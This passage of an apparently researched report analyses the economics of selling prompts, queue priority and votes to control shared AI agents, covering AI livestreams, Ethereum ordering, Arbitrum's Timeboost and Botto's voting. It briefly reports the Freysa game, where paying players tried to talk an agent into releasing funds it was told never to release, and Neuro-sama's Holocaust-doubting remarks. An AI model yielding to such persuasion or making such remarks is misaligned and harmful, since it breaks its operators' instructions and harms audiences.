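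A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each paid message as proactive or not using a short video clip around it. One of the researchers checked 50 of the 1,398 messages from the three channels and agreed with the model every time. The model's error rate could still be as high as about 6%, but that is too small to explain a gap between 85% and less than half. A bigger worry is that many messages are both reactive and proactive, like a joke about the last answer that ends in a question. The model could answer "both", but the results don't show these messages separately.

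"Proactive" also describes what the viewer was trying to do, and the study doesn't report how often or for how long the agent went along with it. It doesn't measure what anyone else lost, either. The survey had no question about whether other people's paid messages spoiled the show, and the logs don't show which free questions the agent would have answered instead. An operator could learn more from its existing data by checking whether people leave in the two minutes after a paid message.

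### What other viewers think of prompts

Some nonpayers probably enjoy the paid prompts. In Ye and colleagues' survey, 92% of respondents said fun interaction between the community and the AI was important in first attracting them, and 90% said the same of the unpredictable atmosphere. Most respondents came from fan groups and more than half watched almost daily, so the survey missed anyone who had become bored and left.

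Gutierrez, Akdag and colleagues (2026), in *Livestream communities for AI-generated video content*, surveyed 60 viewers of channels that show AI-generated video, some of it made from viewers' prompts. Respondents were more engaged by the AI's interactions and by users' prompts than by the other viewers. They also reported toxicity from several sources, and those who saw more of it tended to feel a weaker sense of community. The sample is small, and the finding about prompts in general doesn't show that viewers like prompts that were given priority because someone paid.

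Wei and colleagues studied 108,000 Reddit posts and 136,000 YouTube comments about Neuro-sama. They found that viewers see the agent's mistakes as part of its charm, and that fans' running jokes and stories have shaped its character so much that it can differ greatly from the original design. People who pay for a prompt are therefore steering a character that nonpayers helped create, which is a reason not to exclude nonpayers.

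An unsafe reply to a tipped prompt can also get the channel banned, which takes the show away from every viewer, whether or not they paid. *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) analyzed 1,891 comments on clips of Neuro-sama and found viewers worried about how anyone could moderate an AI speaking live. They had reason to worry, because Twitch temporarily banned the channel in early 2023 after Neuro-sama made remarks that cast doubt on the Holocaust. A tipped prompt therefore needs the same safety checks as a free one, and the terms of sale should allow the operator to refuse it.

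### Freysa and the rising fee

In November 2024, an AI agent called Freysa went online with control of a pot of cryptocurrency and an instruction never to give it away. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and a player who got it to release the pot would keep the money. *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (The Block, 2024) reports that the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, up to a maximum of $4,500. The operator added 70% of all fees to the pot. A player won $47,316.05 after 195 people had made 482 attempts.

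Under this schedule, message number *n* costs

10 × 1.0078^(*n* − 1) dollars,

so the fee doubles about every 89 messages. The 100th message costs about $22, the 300th about $102 and the 482nd about $420. To find the message at which the fee reaches some amount *F*, turn the formula round:

*n* = 1 + ln(*F*/10) / ln(1.0078).

Some accounts put the final fee at $443, and The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* puts it at $449.22. Under the formula, the fee reaches those amounts at the 489th message and about the 491st, so both are slightly high for a game with 482 attempts. ForkLog's *AI Bot Challenge* recorded a fee of $379 after 461 messages, when the formula gives $359. Players paid in the cryptocurrency ether, so a 5% to 7% rise in its dollar price would explain all these gaps.

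The fee schedule would have brought in about $53,000 from 482 messages, half of it from the last 86. The pot's 70 percent share would have been $37,000, so about $10,000 of the pot must have come from elsewhere, perhaps a starting sum or the rise in ether's price.

People kept paying hundreds of dollars because the pot grew with the fee. If 70% of fees go into the pot and each fee is 0.78% higher than the last, the pot approaches 0.70/0.0078, or about 90 times the current fee. A player who cared only about the money could therefore justify sending a message if they thought it had more than about a 1.1% chance of winning. Some may also have paid just to be last, since a smaller prize went to the last person to send a message if time ran out. A song request on a livestream has no pot, so demand would presumably fall much sooner as the price rose.

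On a livestream, a rising fee would mostly reward people for being early. Neuro-sama received about 105 paid messages per broadcast. If the first message cost $5 and the fee rose at Freysa's rate, the last would cost $11.22, assuming nobody dropped out. An operator who wants the fee to follow demand should also let it fall when nobody is buying, unlike Freysa's fee, which only went up.

The price changed several times in later rounds. In Act II, the second game, the maximum fee was just $20. Freysa's explanation, which its developers passed on to The Block, was that the cost of the first game had scared many people off. As in the first game, 70% of fees went into the pot, which reached $12,920.08. If it all came from fees of $20 or less, players must have sent at least 923 messages, nearly twice as many as in the first game. In Act III, the maximum fee was $200, 80% of fees went into the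 pot, and the pot reached $20,843.04.

Act IV, in February 2025, replaced the message fee with a flat entry price of 0.1 ether, later 0.09. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* describes a contest in which more than 1,200 AI "twins", each representing a player, tried to influence one another for a prize above $200,000. Many players still complained that the game favored influencers, because it gave points for recruiting others and well-known names took most of the top places in the first few days. Several later slipped down the rankings. A flat price stops people from buying extra influence, but those with a large following can still gain it in other ways.

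### Who is harmed

With Freysa, the people who lost out were mainly other players. Each message raised the price of the next, by about $3.30 towards the end, and shut out anyone who couldn't afford it. According to ForkLog, earlier messages also affected how the agent responded to later ones, so players were paying to message an agent that strangers had already influenced. Only one of the 195 players won. The developers say 15% of fees went back to players, which would have made up for only a little of this. But all the players had chosen to take part under published rules, each fee raised a prize they could win, and anyone who wasn't interested could ignore the game.

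On a livestream, most of the people who lose out when an operator sells prompts never agreed to the arrangement. Their loss is hard to measure, so this is only a rough estimate. Suppose an agent can give one reply every 30 seconds, the limit in DLIOS, or 120 an hour. At Neuro-sama's rate, paid messages would take up about 41 of those replies, leaving 79 for everyone else. Viewers send up to 6,900 free questions and requests an hour, so each one would have about a 1.1% chance of a reply, compared with about 1.7% if the operator sold no prompts.

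So a viewer with a free question would probably get no answer either way. Payment changes the content of the show more. Under these assumptions, about 1.6% of the people who chat would set the topic for a third of the agent's replies, and everyone would hear those replies. That could improve the show if those people ask good questions.

### Highest tip first in the running example

In the earlier example, 99 viewers would each pay $1 for an hour of the community project, and one wealthy viewer would pay $200 for the stunt. Suppose the agent follows the request with the highest tip.

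The stunt wins with a tip of $1.01, far less than $200, because the rule compares single tips and the largest tip for the project is $1. The other 99 viewers together lose 99 units of welfare, and the wealthy viewer gains 5. At AI Village's $115 an hour, $1.01 pays for 32 seconds of extra running time, while $200 would have paid for about 1.7 hours.

Highest tip first can go wrong even when everyone has the same income, because it never adds up the tips on the other side. With equal incomes, the 5 units of welfare that the viewer gets from the stunt are worth $5 to that viewer. A $5 tip still beats ninety-nine separate tips of $1, so the agent performs the stunt even though the audience loses nearly twenty times as much welfare as the buyer gains.

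An operator can fix that part by letting viewers pool their money on one request. If all 99 contribute their dollar, the project beats the $5 offer. It still loses to the wealthy viewer, who now has to pay more than $99, enough for about 52 minutes of extra running time. If only 20 contribute because the rest leave it to others, the stunt costs $20.01.

The other pricing rules don't protect the project either. At a fixed price or minimum tip of $5, the wealthy viewer buys and none of the other 99 do. A fee that starts at $5 and rises at Freysa's rate excludes those 99 from the start and doesn't pass $200 until the 476th message. When a request occupies the agent for a whole hour, the price has to account for what everyone else loses. These simpler rules better suit requests that take half a minute, where a bad one does little damage.

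### Keeping some replies for unpaid chat

Ye and colleagues recommend that AI streamers answer paid messages first but still give ordinary chat some chance of a reply. They worry that if only people who pay can take part, fans with little money will give up and the community that makes the show worth watching will weaken. They also want platforms to disclose what a payment buys, and they suggest a waiting period for people who send paid messages in quick succession, to discourage unhealthy attachment.

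Nobody seems to have tested the advice about unpaid chat on a live channel. An operator could do so fairly easily by reserving one reply in five for free messages on randomly chosen evenings, announcing this at the start, and comparing those evenings with the rest. At 120 replies an hour, 24 would be reserved. Neuro-sama's 41 paid messages would fit into the remaining 96, so payers would lose very little. On a typical evening, free chat would already get more than 24 replies, so the promise would matter during special events, when paid messages could otherwise fill the whole hour.

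The operator could judge the result sooner by counting how many people who had never paid came back to chat the following week than by comparing income. Income varies so much between broadcasts, even on Neuro-sama's relatively steady channel, that detecting a 20% drop would take about 70 evenings of each kind.

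## Selling places in the queue

An operator can also accept every request and sell only places in the queue, so that paid requests go ahead of unpaid ones. This seems milder than selling prompts, because the agent eventually carries out everyone's request. But everyone a payer overtakes waits longer, and the delays can be surprisingly large when the agent is busy.

### How one person's place affects everyone else's

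Suppose a shared agent takes two minutes on average to handle a prompt, so it can handle 30 an hour, and it receives 27. Its load, written *ρ*, is 27/30, or 0.9. If the prompts arrived at even intervals and took exactly two minutes each, nobody would wait. But several people may write at once, some prompts take much longer than others, and the agent can't use earlier idle time to handle later prompts. If arrivals are random and service times follow an exponential distribution (many short prompts and a few long ones), the average wait before the agent starts on a prompt is 18 minutes.

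To see why, let *W*₀ be the average time the agent still needs for whatever it is doing when a new prompt arrives. It is busy 90% of the time and then needs another two minutes on average, so *W*₀ is 1.8 minutes. If the agent takes prompts in order of arrival, the average wait is

*W* = *W*₀ / (1 − *ρ*) = 1.8 / 0.1 = 18 minutes.

Now let a share *q* of the prompts come with a payment for priority. The agent finishes the prompt it is on, then takes paid prompts before free ones. Payers wait only for the current prompt and for other payers, so the load that matters to them is *qρ*. Nonpayers wait for everyone ahead of them and also for payers who arrive later. The average waits are

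*W*(payers) = *W*₀ / (1 − *qρ*)

*W*(nonpayers) = *W*₀ / ((1 − *qρ*)(1 − *ρ*)).

| Share who buy priority | Payers wait | Nonpayers wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 18 min | 18 min |
| 20% | 2.2 min | 22 min | 18 min |
| 80% | 6.4 min | 64 min | 18 min |
| Everybody | 18 min | – | 18 min |

The average stays at 18 minutes because selling priority doesn't make the agent work faster. If a prompt overtakes five others, its sender saves about ten minutes and the five people behind it each wait about two minutes longer. Queueing theorists call the general version the conservation law. With several groups of customers, the sum of each group's load times its average wait is always *ρW*₀ / (1 − *ρ*), whichever group goes first.

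The law assumes that the agent never sits idle while someone is waiting, that it doesn't choose prompts by length, and that nobody gives up. The last assumption often fails. If nonpayers leave after half an hour, the average wait goes down, but only because some people never get an answer.

The length of a request matters too. In the running example, a wealthy viewer wants an hour-long stunt. The agent in this queue has only six spare minutes an hour, so it would need at least ten hours to catch up afterward. An operator who sells priority at a flat price should therefore limit it to short requests.

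### Bribes of any size

The classic model of buying a place comes from Kleinrock (1967), in *Optimum Bribing for Queue Position*. Each customer pays a bribe of any size before seeing the queue, and then stands behind everyone who paid at least as much and ahead of everyone who paid less. The average wait for someone who pays *x* is

*W*(*x*) = *W*₀ / (1 − *ρ* + *ρB*(*x*))²

where *B*(*x*) is the share of customers who pay *x* or less. In the example, the highest bidder waits 1.8 minutes and the person in the middle about 6. Someone who pays nothing while everybody else pays something waits three hours. About three-quarters of people wait less than they would in order of arrival, and the rest make up for it. Only rank matters, so if everyone doubles their bribe, all the waits stay the same.

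Kleinrock's formula also covers an overloaded agent. If 60 prompts an hour arrive and the agent can handle 30, prompts from the higher-paying half still have a finite average wait, while the backlog of other prompts keeps growing. Free chat on a popular livestream is overloaded in this way, so selling priority there determines whether a prompt gets a reply at all, much as selling prompts does.

Kleinrock then gives each customer an "impatience factor", the cost in dollars of each second they wait. For any given average bribe, the total cost is lowest when more impatient people always pay more. This is a good argument for selling priority if impatience in dollars measures how much people mind waiting. But Kleinrock expected wealthier customers to pay larger bribes, so the order of the queue also depends on wealth.

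### Buying because other people buy

Kleinrock's model doesn't cover how customers choose their bribes. *To Queue or Not to Queue* (Hassin and Haviv, 2003) collects later research on what happens when each customer makes the best choice for themselves, given what the others do. In the simplest case, customers can buy priority at a single price, can't see the queue, and all mind waiting equally.

In this case, buying becomes more attractive as more people buy, which they call following the crowd. Priority lets a payer overtake nonpayers, but it also stops later payers from overtaking. In the example, a person who buys priority when nobody else does saves 16.2 minutes. If 80% of the others buy it, the saving is 58 minutes, and if all of them do, it is 162 minutes. (Hassin and Haviv let a payer interrupt a request that the agent has already started, which makes each saving about a tenth larger.)

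Suppose everyone values a minute of waiting at 10 cents. There are three possibilities:

- Below $1.62, everyone buys, whatever the others do.
- Above $16.20, nobody buys.
- At prices in between, it could go either way. If the price is $5 and people expect more than about 75% of the others to buy, they should buy too. If they expect fewer, they shouldn't.

If everyone pays $5, the operator collects $135 an hour and the queue runs in order of arrival, as it did when it was free. Each person pays to avoid being overtaken by the others. Hassin and Haviv point out that the option to buy makes everyone worse off in this case. The same is true if only some people buy, because the time payers save is worth no more to them than the price, and nonpayers wait longer.

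Letting people see the queue doesn't remove the uncertainty. A natural strategy is then to buy priority only when the queue reaches a certain length, but the right length depends on what later arrivals will do. More than one length can be right, which Hassin and Haviv, in *Equilibrium Threshold Strategies*, trace to the same tendency to copy others. At a load of 0.9, as many as ten lengths can each be the right choice if everyone else uses it.

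A seller may be able to earn more from real customers than from perfectly rational ones. In the experiments in *Paid Priority in Service Systems Theory and Experiments*, people tolerated higher fees than they should have. An operator therefore can't conclude from strong sales of priority that customers are benefiting from it.

### When selling priority reduces the cost of waiting

Reordering the queue can't reduce total waiting time, but it can give the shorter waits to people who lose more money per minute. Suppose 20% of prompts are urgent, and each minute of waiting costs their senders $1, while it costs everyone else 10 cents. Suppose also that the operator charges $5 for priority and only the senders of urgent prompts buy it.

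| | In order of arrival | Priority at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent: cost of waiting | $18.00 | $2.20 |
| Urgent: cost including the fee | $18.00 | $7.20 |
| Other prompts: cost of waiting | $1.80 | $2.20 |
| Average cost of waiting | $5.04 | $2.20 |

The total cost of waiting falls by about $77 an hour. Nonpayers lose 40 cents each, or less than $9 an hour between them, and the operator could compensate them from the $27 it collects. Whether customers benefit depends on the price. At $15, the urgent customers would still buy, but the operator would collect $81 an hour, more than the $77 saved, so customers as a group would be worse off than before. At $1, everyone would buy, and urgent prompts would again wait 18 minutes.

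Auctions don't reliably leave customers better off either. Hassin and Haviv report results for a queue where people bid for their place. If customers' costs per minute of waiting are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, every customer ends up worse off than if they were served in order of arrival, once payments are counted. If the costs follow an exponential distribution, the average customer is neither better nor worse off. If there are two groups with different waiting costs, the average customer can gain. *Priority Queues and Consumer Surplus* (2018) also finds that the effect on customers depends on how waiting costs vary, and on how customers value the service. These results leave out any good the operator does with the money.

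The example also treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. With the Treasury's exponent of 1.3, people who earn about 5.9 times as much as everyone else, but mind waiting no more, would also offer ten times as much to save a minute. If that is why the 20% pay, selling them priority produces no gain in welfare and only moves waiting from richer people to poorer ones. An operator could check by reading the paid prompts. If they concern deadlines and broken systems, the people paying probably do have more urgent needs, which is unlikely if the prompts look much like the free ones.

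Fees can also reduce waiting by discouraging some prompts. If three of the 27 prompts an hour stop coming, the average wait falls from 18 minutes to 8, a bigger improvement than any reordering could make. Hassin and Haviv show that, under certain assumptions, bidding for places discourages the right number of prompts. Someone who bids nothing goes to the back and delays nobody, so they join only if the answer is worth the entire wait. A small charge on every prompt would also discourage people, without giving richer customers a better place.

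When some requests are much longer than others, the operator should also consider length. The *Cμ* rule, which minimises total waiting cost, divides the cost of a minute's wait by the request's expected length and serves the highest result first. A one-minute question whose sender loses 10 cents per minute of waiting goes ahead of a four-minute task whose sender loses 30 cents per minute. Even an operator who charges nothing can shorten the average wait by taking quick requests first.

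### Why a seller may want the free queue to be slow

Priority is worth very little when the ordinary queue is short. Suppose the operator in the example could raise the agent's capacity from 30 prompts an hour to 40. If 20% of customers buy priority, the nonpayers' wait would fall from 22 minutes to 3.6. But priority would then save a payer only 2.4 minutes instead of 20. The most that urgent customers would pay would drop from almost $20 to $2.43, and the operator's maximum income from them would drop from $107 an hour to $13. Everyone who uses the agent would benefit from the upgrade, but the operator would have to pay for it and would lose most of this potential income.

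Slower service doesn't always bring in more money. Lui (1985), studying whether officials can collect larger bribes by working slowly, warns that some customers will leave when the wait gets too long. *Decentralized regulation of a queue* (1995) finds that when people bid for priority, the most profitable speed of service is at or below the speed that is best for society. The incentive to slow down is weaker where customers can go elsewhere, but a town's residents usually have only one town agent.

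Hassin and Haviv also describe what happens when a profit-seeking operator can offer any number of priority levels and people can see the queue. Each newcomer pays enough to go to the front, so the agent always serves the latest arrival first. Customers as a group gain nothing from the service, because the fees and the waiting use up all its value.

An operator can reassure users who don't pay by publishing the average free wait every week and promising to spend income from priority sales on more capacity whenever that wait exceeds a set limit. If people then stop buying priority because the free wait is short enough, the promise has worked.

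### When the order changes the answers

When an agent has shared memory, the order in which it takes requests can change the answers as well as the waiting times. Ordinary queueing theory assumes that a request gives the same result whenever it is taken. In the hospital database example from *No Attacker Needed*, user C got a wrong answer because the agent had stored user B's definition of "last year". If C had gone first, C's answer would have been right. By paying to go ahead of C, B could spoil C's answer while delaying it by only a minute or two.

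The front of the queue isn't always the best place. If one viewer tells the agent to paint a virtual town hall blue and a later viewer tells it to paint it red, the hall ends up red. The conservation law doesn't account for this because it covers only waiting time.

The best evidence on selling places in a queue where order matters comes from blockchains. Ethereum is a shared computer, run in sync by machines around the world, that carries out transactions one after another in batches called blocks. Many are trades, and an early trade can change the price of the next one or use up an offer that a later trader wanted. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied trading bots that competed for early places by offering higher fees.

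One contest in November 2018 began when somebody, probably by mistake, offered to buy a token at ten times the market rate. The first trader to respond could buy the tokens for less elsewhere on the exchange and sell them to that person for a gain of about $267. Two bots bid against each other to go first. One opened with a fee rate of 25.10, and within five seconds they had pushed the rate above 130. The winner paid a fee of about $5. The loser's transaction went into the same block and failed because the offer had gone, but still cost its owner about $1.50. The bots kept raising their bids for several more seconds because they hadn't yet received the result.

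Most of these opportunities attracted only one bot. Daian and colleagues estimate that the median winner kept 65% of the revenue across almost 139,000 such trades. The people on the other side of the trades sometimes left public comments begging the bots' owners to return the money. The comments can't be verified, but the trades that prompted them are on record. Some of the people who lost the most from this probably didn't know that places in the queue were for sale.

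Daian and colleagues also warned about miners, the people who then chose the order of transactions. Miners could take the profitable trades for themselves and, if the profits were large enough, would have a reason to rewrite past blocks. The operator of a shared agent has similar powers. They can read every request before choosing which goes first, and may be able to restore an earlier copy of the agent's memory. A public log of when each request arrived and when the agent took it would make abuse easier to spot.

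### How blockchains sell order now

Ethereum has since made the sale more organised. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) describes how specialist firms called builders collect transactions, along with tips and direct payments, and arrange them into blocks. The builders bid through intermediaries called relays, and the participant whose turn it is to propose a block signs the one with the highest bid. Proposers therefore don't have to work out profitable orderings themselves, but power has still concentrated. According to *Boost+* (2026), a single large source of transactions, Banana Gun, can give the builder Titan a dominant position in the auction.

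Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, sells priority more simply. Since April 17, 2025, its Timeboost system has auctioned a fast lane one minute at a time. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The system processes the winner's transactions immediately and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds. According to *TimeBoost* (2025), the network processes transactions in order of arrival if no bid exceeds the reserve price.

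Timeboost was partly meant to stop traders from spending money on ever-faster connections and flooding the network with attempts. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) examines the results using 494,608 auctions and 48.5 million fast-lane transactions, in data that now run to April 2026. Three bidders won 99.74% of the auctions. About 30% of fast-lane transactions failed, compared with about 12% of ordinary ones. The share of all transactions that failed fell slightly after the launch, from 13.8% to 12.6%, so flooding may have eased a little, but the data can't show whether Timeboost was the cause.

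The auctions brought in about $7.1 million in their first year, but the income didn't last. Gattaca's Kairos service had begun winning the fast lane and reselling access to it per transaction. In February 2026 the two largest bidders apparently started using Kairos instead of bidding against it, and Kairos then won 91% of the auctions. The average price of a minute, previously around $10 to $30, fell to $5.65.

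Arbitrum was also selling time in larger pieces than buyers needed. In an average minute, the winner used the fast lane in only 11% of the blocks. Kairos let buyers pay for only the part they wanted, and an operator who sells priority by the hour should expect somebody to do the same.

These buyers are trading firms that know almost exactly what an early place is worth. Livestream viewers who want a song sooner don't make that calculation, so three firms are unlikely to dominate a streamer's queue. The operator of an agent that hands out money, tickets or appointments is in a position much more like Arbitrum's, and should expect a few professional buyers to take nearly all the early places.

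### Buying speed from an AI company

AI companies already sell priority for ordinary requests to their models. Google's *Priority inference* describes a tier of its Gemini service that costs 75% to 100% more than the standard one. Google puts these requests ahead of standard traffic and aims to answer them in seconds, compared with "seconds to minutes" for standard requests. By default, a customer's priority limit is 0.3 times their standard limit. Requests above the priority limit go through at standard speed and price.

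Customers who pay for an earlier place in the queue are buying speed but not control, because one customer's request doesn't change another's answer. If a bank pays to have its fraud checks done first, a student waiting behind it gets the same essay feedback a little later.

The 0.3 limit caps how much priority traffic each customer can send, but it doesn't guarantee nonpayers a share of the service. A customer who sends little may send all of it as priority. If most customers did so, standard requests could still wait behind a long line of paid ones.

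Google's price is of very little use to an operator deciding what to charge on an agent with shared memory, because going first there can also change other people's answers.

### Keeping the free queue moving

The simplest way for an operator who sells priority to protect nonpayers is to cap the share of prompts that are paid for. If the agent in the example accepts payment for at most 20% of prompts, nonpayers wait no more than 22 minutes on average, however many people want to pay. The limit is just under 20 minutes with a 10% cap and 33 minutes with a 50% cap. A cap also keeps everybody from buying priority, which would leave nobody ahead. But it limits only the average wait, so a nonpayer can still occasionally wait for hours.

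Ageing gives more help to those who have waited longest. Every request gains priority as it waits, and a payer's request gains it faster. In the version studied by Haviv and Ravner (2015), in *Strategic Bidding in an Accumulating Priority Queue*, customers choose how fast by how much they pay. Suppose a paid prompt gains four points a minute and a free one gains one. A free prompt that has waited 40 minutes then goes ahead of any paid prompt that has waited less than ten. If *r* is the free rate divided by the paid rate, here ¼, nonpayers wait on average

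*W* / (1 − *qρ*(1 − *r*)).

| Share who pay | Payers, strict priority | Nonpayers, strict priority | Payers, with ageing | Nonpayers, with ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 min | 22 min | 6.8 min | 21 min |
| 80% | 6.4 min | 64 min | 12.7 min | 39 min |

Ageing makes little difference to the average nonpayer when few people pay, but a large difference when most do. It also makes priority less valuable, so the operator will earn less from each sale. Even with ageing, customers may copy one another's payments. Haviv and Ravner find that when others pay more, people sometimes pay more too and sometimes pay less.

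Alternating is the easiest rule to explain to an audience. The agent takes one paid prompt, then one free prompt, and skips a turn only when that line is empty. The tenth person in the free line knows that at most ten paid prompts can go first, so the wait will be about 40 minutes at worst if prompts take their usual two minutes. Alternating also discourages people from buying just because others do, because the paid line becomes the slower one if more than half the prompts are paid. An operator who wants to sell more than half the places can take three paid prompts for each free one.

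For most shared agents, a cap of around 20% is the best starting point, since it delays nonpayers by about four minutes and still gives payers nearly all the benefit of going first. An agent that people rely on should also use ageing, because its longest waits do the most harm. A livestream may do better with alternating, which viewers can check.

None of these rules helps user C, whose problem was the memory that B's prompt left behind. For requests like B's, the operator can check whether swapping two people's places in the queue would change what either of them gets. If it would, the operator should handle those requests in order of arrival and sell priority only for requests where it wouldn't. Where even a fraction of a second's lead is valuable, order of arrival favors whoever has the fastest connection, so it is better to collect requests for a minute and draw lots, with one entry per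 person.

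## Selling votes: one dollar one vote, and the quadratic alternative

A vote can settle a conflict between two requests by picking one and dropping the other, whereas a queue only decides which one the agent carries out last. An operator can sell votes much as it sells prompts. The people behind the AI artist Botto have in effect sold votes since October 2021.

### How votes steer Botto

According to Yu and Wohl's *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (2026), Botto generates up to 70,000 images each week, and a "taste model" trained on earlier votes picks 350 of them. An online community then votes on these, and the project auctions the winner. KVIA, a Texas television station, reports that the community has more than 28,000 members, about 5,000 of them active, and that the pictures have sold for more than $6 million.

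Members who want more votes buy a crypto token called BOTTO and "stake" it, which means locking it up while they vote. Botto's *Voting Points (VP)* gives the exchange rate:

points for the week = tokens staked × share of the week remaining.

Someone who stakes 1,000 tokens before the week starts gets 1,000 points, and someone who stakes them halfway through gets 500. Anyone who logs in gets 100 free points, so 10,000 tokens staked before the week starts earn as many points as 100 free accounts. Unused points expire at the end of the week.

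Some members also get points from passes, which no longer follow the one-token-one-point rule. In *BIP-103*, a proposal to Botto's members, MannyBotto (2026) reports that 471 passes issued through the auction site SuperRare each bring 1,225 points a week. Together they bring about 577,000 points, more than all 5,000 active members combined get from logging in. Nine other sets of passes appeared without the members' approval. The proposal would cut the SuperRare passes to one point each.

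Points mainly determine which picture goes to auction. On the last day of the week, voters see the 15 leading pictures in random order and can boost their favorites up to five times. Botto limited each boost to 100 points until October 2022. Each week, the project also removes the 349 losing pictures with the fewest points and gives the other 1,050 another chance.

Votes also train the AI. According to *Botto* (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022), they shape both the model that writes the prompts and the models that pick the 350 images. Extra points seem to count for much less in training than in the weekly vote. Botto's *FAQ* says all votes are equal in training, however many points stand behind them. Yu and Wohl give a slightly different account, in which points have some effect but many separate voters can outweigh one account that spends more. Either way, a large holder can more easily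 buy influence over this week's picture than over the AI's style a year from now. Any operator whose agent learns from its users could also give extra points less weight in training, to limit how long a purchase affects the agent.

The project also returns 40% of its revenue to voters in proportion to the points each person spent that week, so the biggest voters have the most to gain from a picture that sells well.

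Decisions about the project itself, such as its budget and voting rules, go to a separate ballot, in which people with free accounts cannot vote. According to Botto, each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake, the ballot needs a quorum of 500,000 tokens, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes to pass.

Money can't buy all of the agent's decisions. Voters see only the images that the taste model has chosen, and every thirteenth week the community doesn't vote. Instead, the model picks a picture from the system's past output to go with the previous twelve. The share of decisions that nobody can buy therefore goes to the AI rather than to the members who can't afford tokens.

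### Who holds Botto's votes

Yu and Wohl note that Botto's ballots on running the project are public, but its weekly art votes take place inside its app, where outsiders can't inspect them. The best evidence of how concentrated the art votes are comes from the project's own people.

In the interview *Simon Hudson on Algorithmic Evolution*, Fakhr asked Hudson, Botto's co-lead, about a trial of a different voting system. Hudson called the usual system "plutocratic" because people can buy governance power. Hudson thinks large holders have a reason to restrain themselves, because otherwise they would damage the independence of an artist in which they own a large stake.

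MannyBotto (2026), in *BIP-100*, agrees that many large holders hold back, but says that "vote dumping" still sometimes disenfranchises smaller ones. BIP-100 lets anyone with 10,000 staked tokens put their points in a pool for other people to vote with, up to a limit per person. It passed in June 2026 by 2.97 million tokens to none, which doesn't show how many people agreed. Pools would spread the voting over more people, but the holder would still choose who may join.

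The argument about self-restraint applies only to payers who own something that would lose value. A viewer who pays $200 for a stunt and never comes back has no such stake in the livestream.

Voting power is often concentrated where people vote with tokens. In *Is DAO Governance Fostering Democracy?*, Peña-Calvin, Duenas-Cid and Ahmed studied Decentraland, another project governed this way, and found that a few members held much of the voting power but didn't use it. In *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, Weiss (2026) cites a report that a small group of "whales" often settles disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket.

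The effect of concentration on Botto's art is less clear. *In Search of Aesthetic Consensus* (Estorick, 2026) examines the first 52 pictures the project sold and finds that the range of colors narrowed and human figures gave way to other forms. Either a few rich voters or thousands of poor ones with similar taste could have caused these changes.

### Why one buyer can take the whole vote

If votes in the running example cost $1 each and everyone spent what the outcome was worth to them, the wealthy viewer's stunt would beat the other 99 viewers' project by 200 to 99. The actual margin would probably be wider, because few of the 99 would spend their whole dollar on one vote among hundreds.

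An operator might hope to do better by giving everyone one vote and letting them trade, so that people who care little can sell to people who care a lot and both gain. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) models such a market and reports a laboratory experiment with one.

They begin with three voters. Maud and Mary want one option, which is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary. Eve wants the other, which is worth 30 to her. Majority rule picks the first option, although it is worth only 22 in total, so it seems that Eve should buy a vote. But no price makes supply equal demand. Once Eve has two of the three votes, the third is worthless and its owner will sell it for almost nothing. At any positive price there are therefore too many sellers, and at a price of zero Eve wants a vote that nobody has to give her.

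Casella and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring supply and demand to match only on average. Their model has an odd number of voters, *n*, with one vote each. Each voter knows how much they value winning but not how much the others do, and is equally likely to want either option. Voters trade votes at a single price, and then the majority of votes decides.

In the equilibrium they find, every voter offers to sell except the two who care most about the result, and those two either sell or try to buy a majority. If any trade takes place, one person controls the result.

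The price of a vote must leave the voter who values winning second most indifferent between buying and selling. Suppose there are 101 voters, this person values winning at $1, and each vote sells for *p* dollars. Buying the 50 extra votes needed for a majority guarantees the result and leaves 1 − 50*p* dollars. Selling brings in *p* dollars and leaves an even chance that whoever takes control wants the same outcome, for an expected value of 0.5 + *p* dollars. The two are equal when *p* is 1/102, or about one cent, so control of the vote costs about 49 cents. In general, with *n* voters, the price is the second-highest value divided by *n* + 1, as long as the highest value is clearly above the second-highest.

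Votes are cheap because a vote matters only when it could change the result, and a person who expects someone else to take control has little use for one. The voter who cares most about the result doesn't always win, because the voter who cares second most usually tries to buy a majority too. In the model, a random draw decides between them, so with 101 voters the one who cares most gets control only 51% of the time.

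Concentrating power in this way hurts most people in a large group. Under majority rule, a voter in the 101-person model gets their preferred option about 54% of the time, because their own vote sometimes breaks a tie. With the market, the average voter gets it about 50.5% of the time. The market can still produce more total value if one person cares far more than everyone else. If the other 100 people care roughly equally, that person must care about 17 times as much as each of them.

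The wealthy viewer's $200 easily passes that test when everyone else offers $1. But in welfare terms, the wealthy viewer cares only 5 times as much as the others, so the market fails. Casella and colleagues also prove that, for any spread of values, the market does worse than majority rule once the group is large enough.

Caltech students took part in four sessions with five voters and four with nine. Each student received one vote, a preferred option and a value between 1 and 1,000 points for winning. They had two minutes to trade, then voted, and repeated this for 20 rounds. Prices started too high and fell with practice. In six of the eight kinds of market, they were heading toward levels consistent with the theory, if the students disliked risk. One person took control less often than the model predicts, but this became more common with experience and happened in 80% of late rounds in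 the five-voter groups. The total value produced was very close to the prediction.

On a livestream, viewers may already know that nearly everyone wants the project. *Democracy undone* (2014) studies a vote market with a majority and a minority and reaches a harsher result. Only the person who cares most on each side buys votes, and each tries to buy enough to control the decision alone. As the group grows, the minority's chance of winning quickly approaches one-half, even though it is outnumbered.

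The wealthy viewer would need 50 extra votes for a majority of the 100. Even if each seller insisted on $1, the full value of the project to them, the wealthy viewer would pay only $50 for a stunt worth $200. The sellers would be no worse off, but the other 49 viewers would lose the project and get nothing in return.

### Making each extra vote cost more

Quadratic voting charges *v*² for *v* votes on one question, in money or in credits. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. People can also buy fractions of a vote, and half a vote costs 25 cents. This makes full control expensive but lets someone who barely cares buy a small say for almost nothing.

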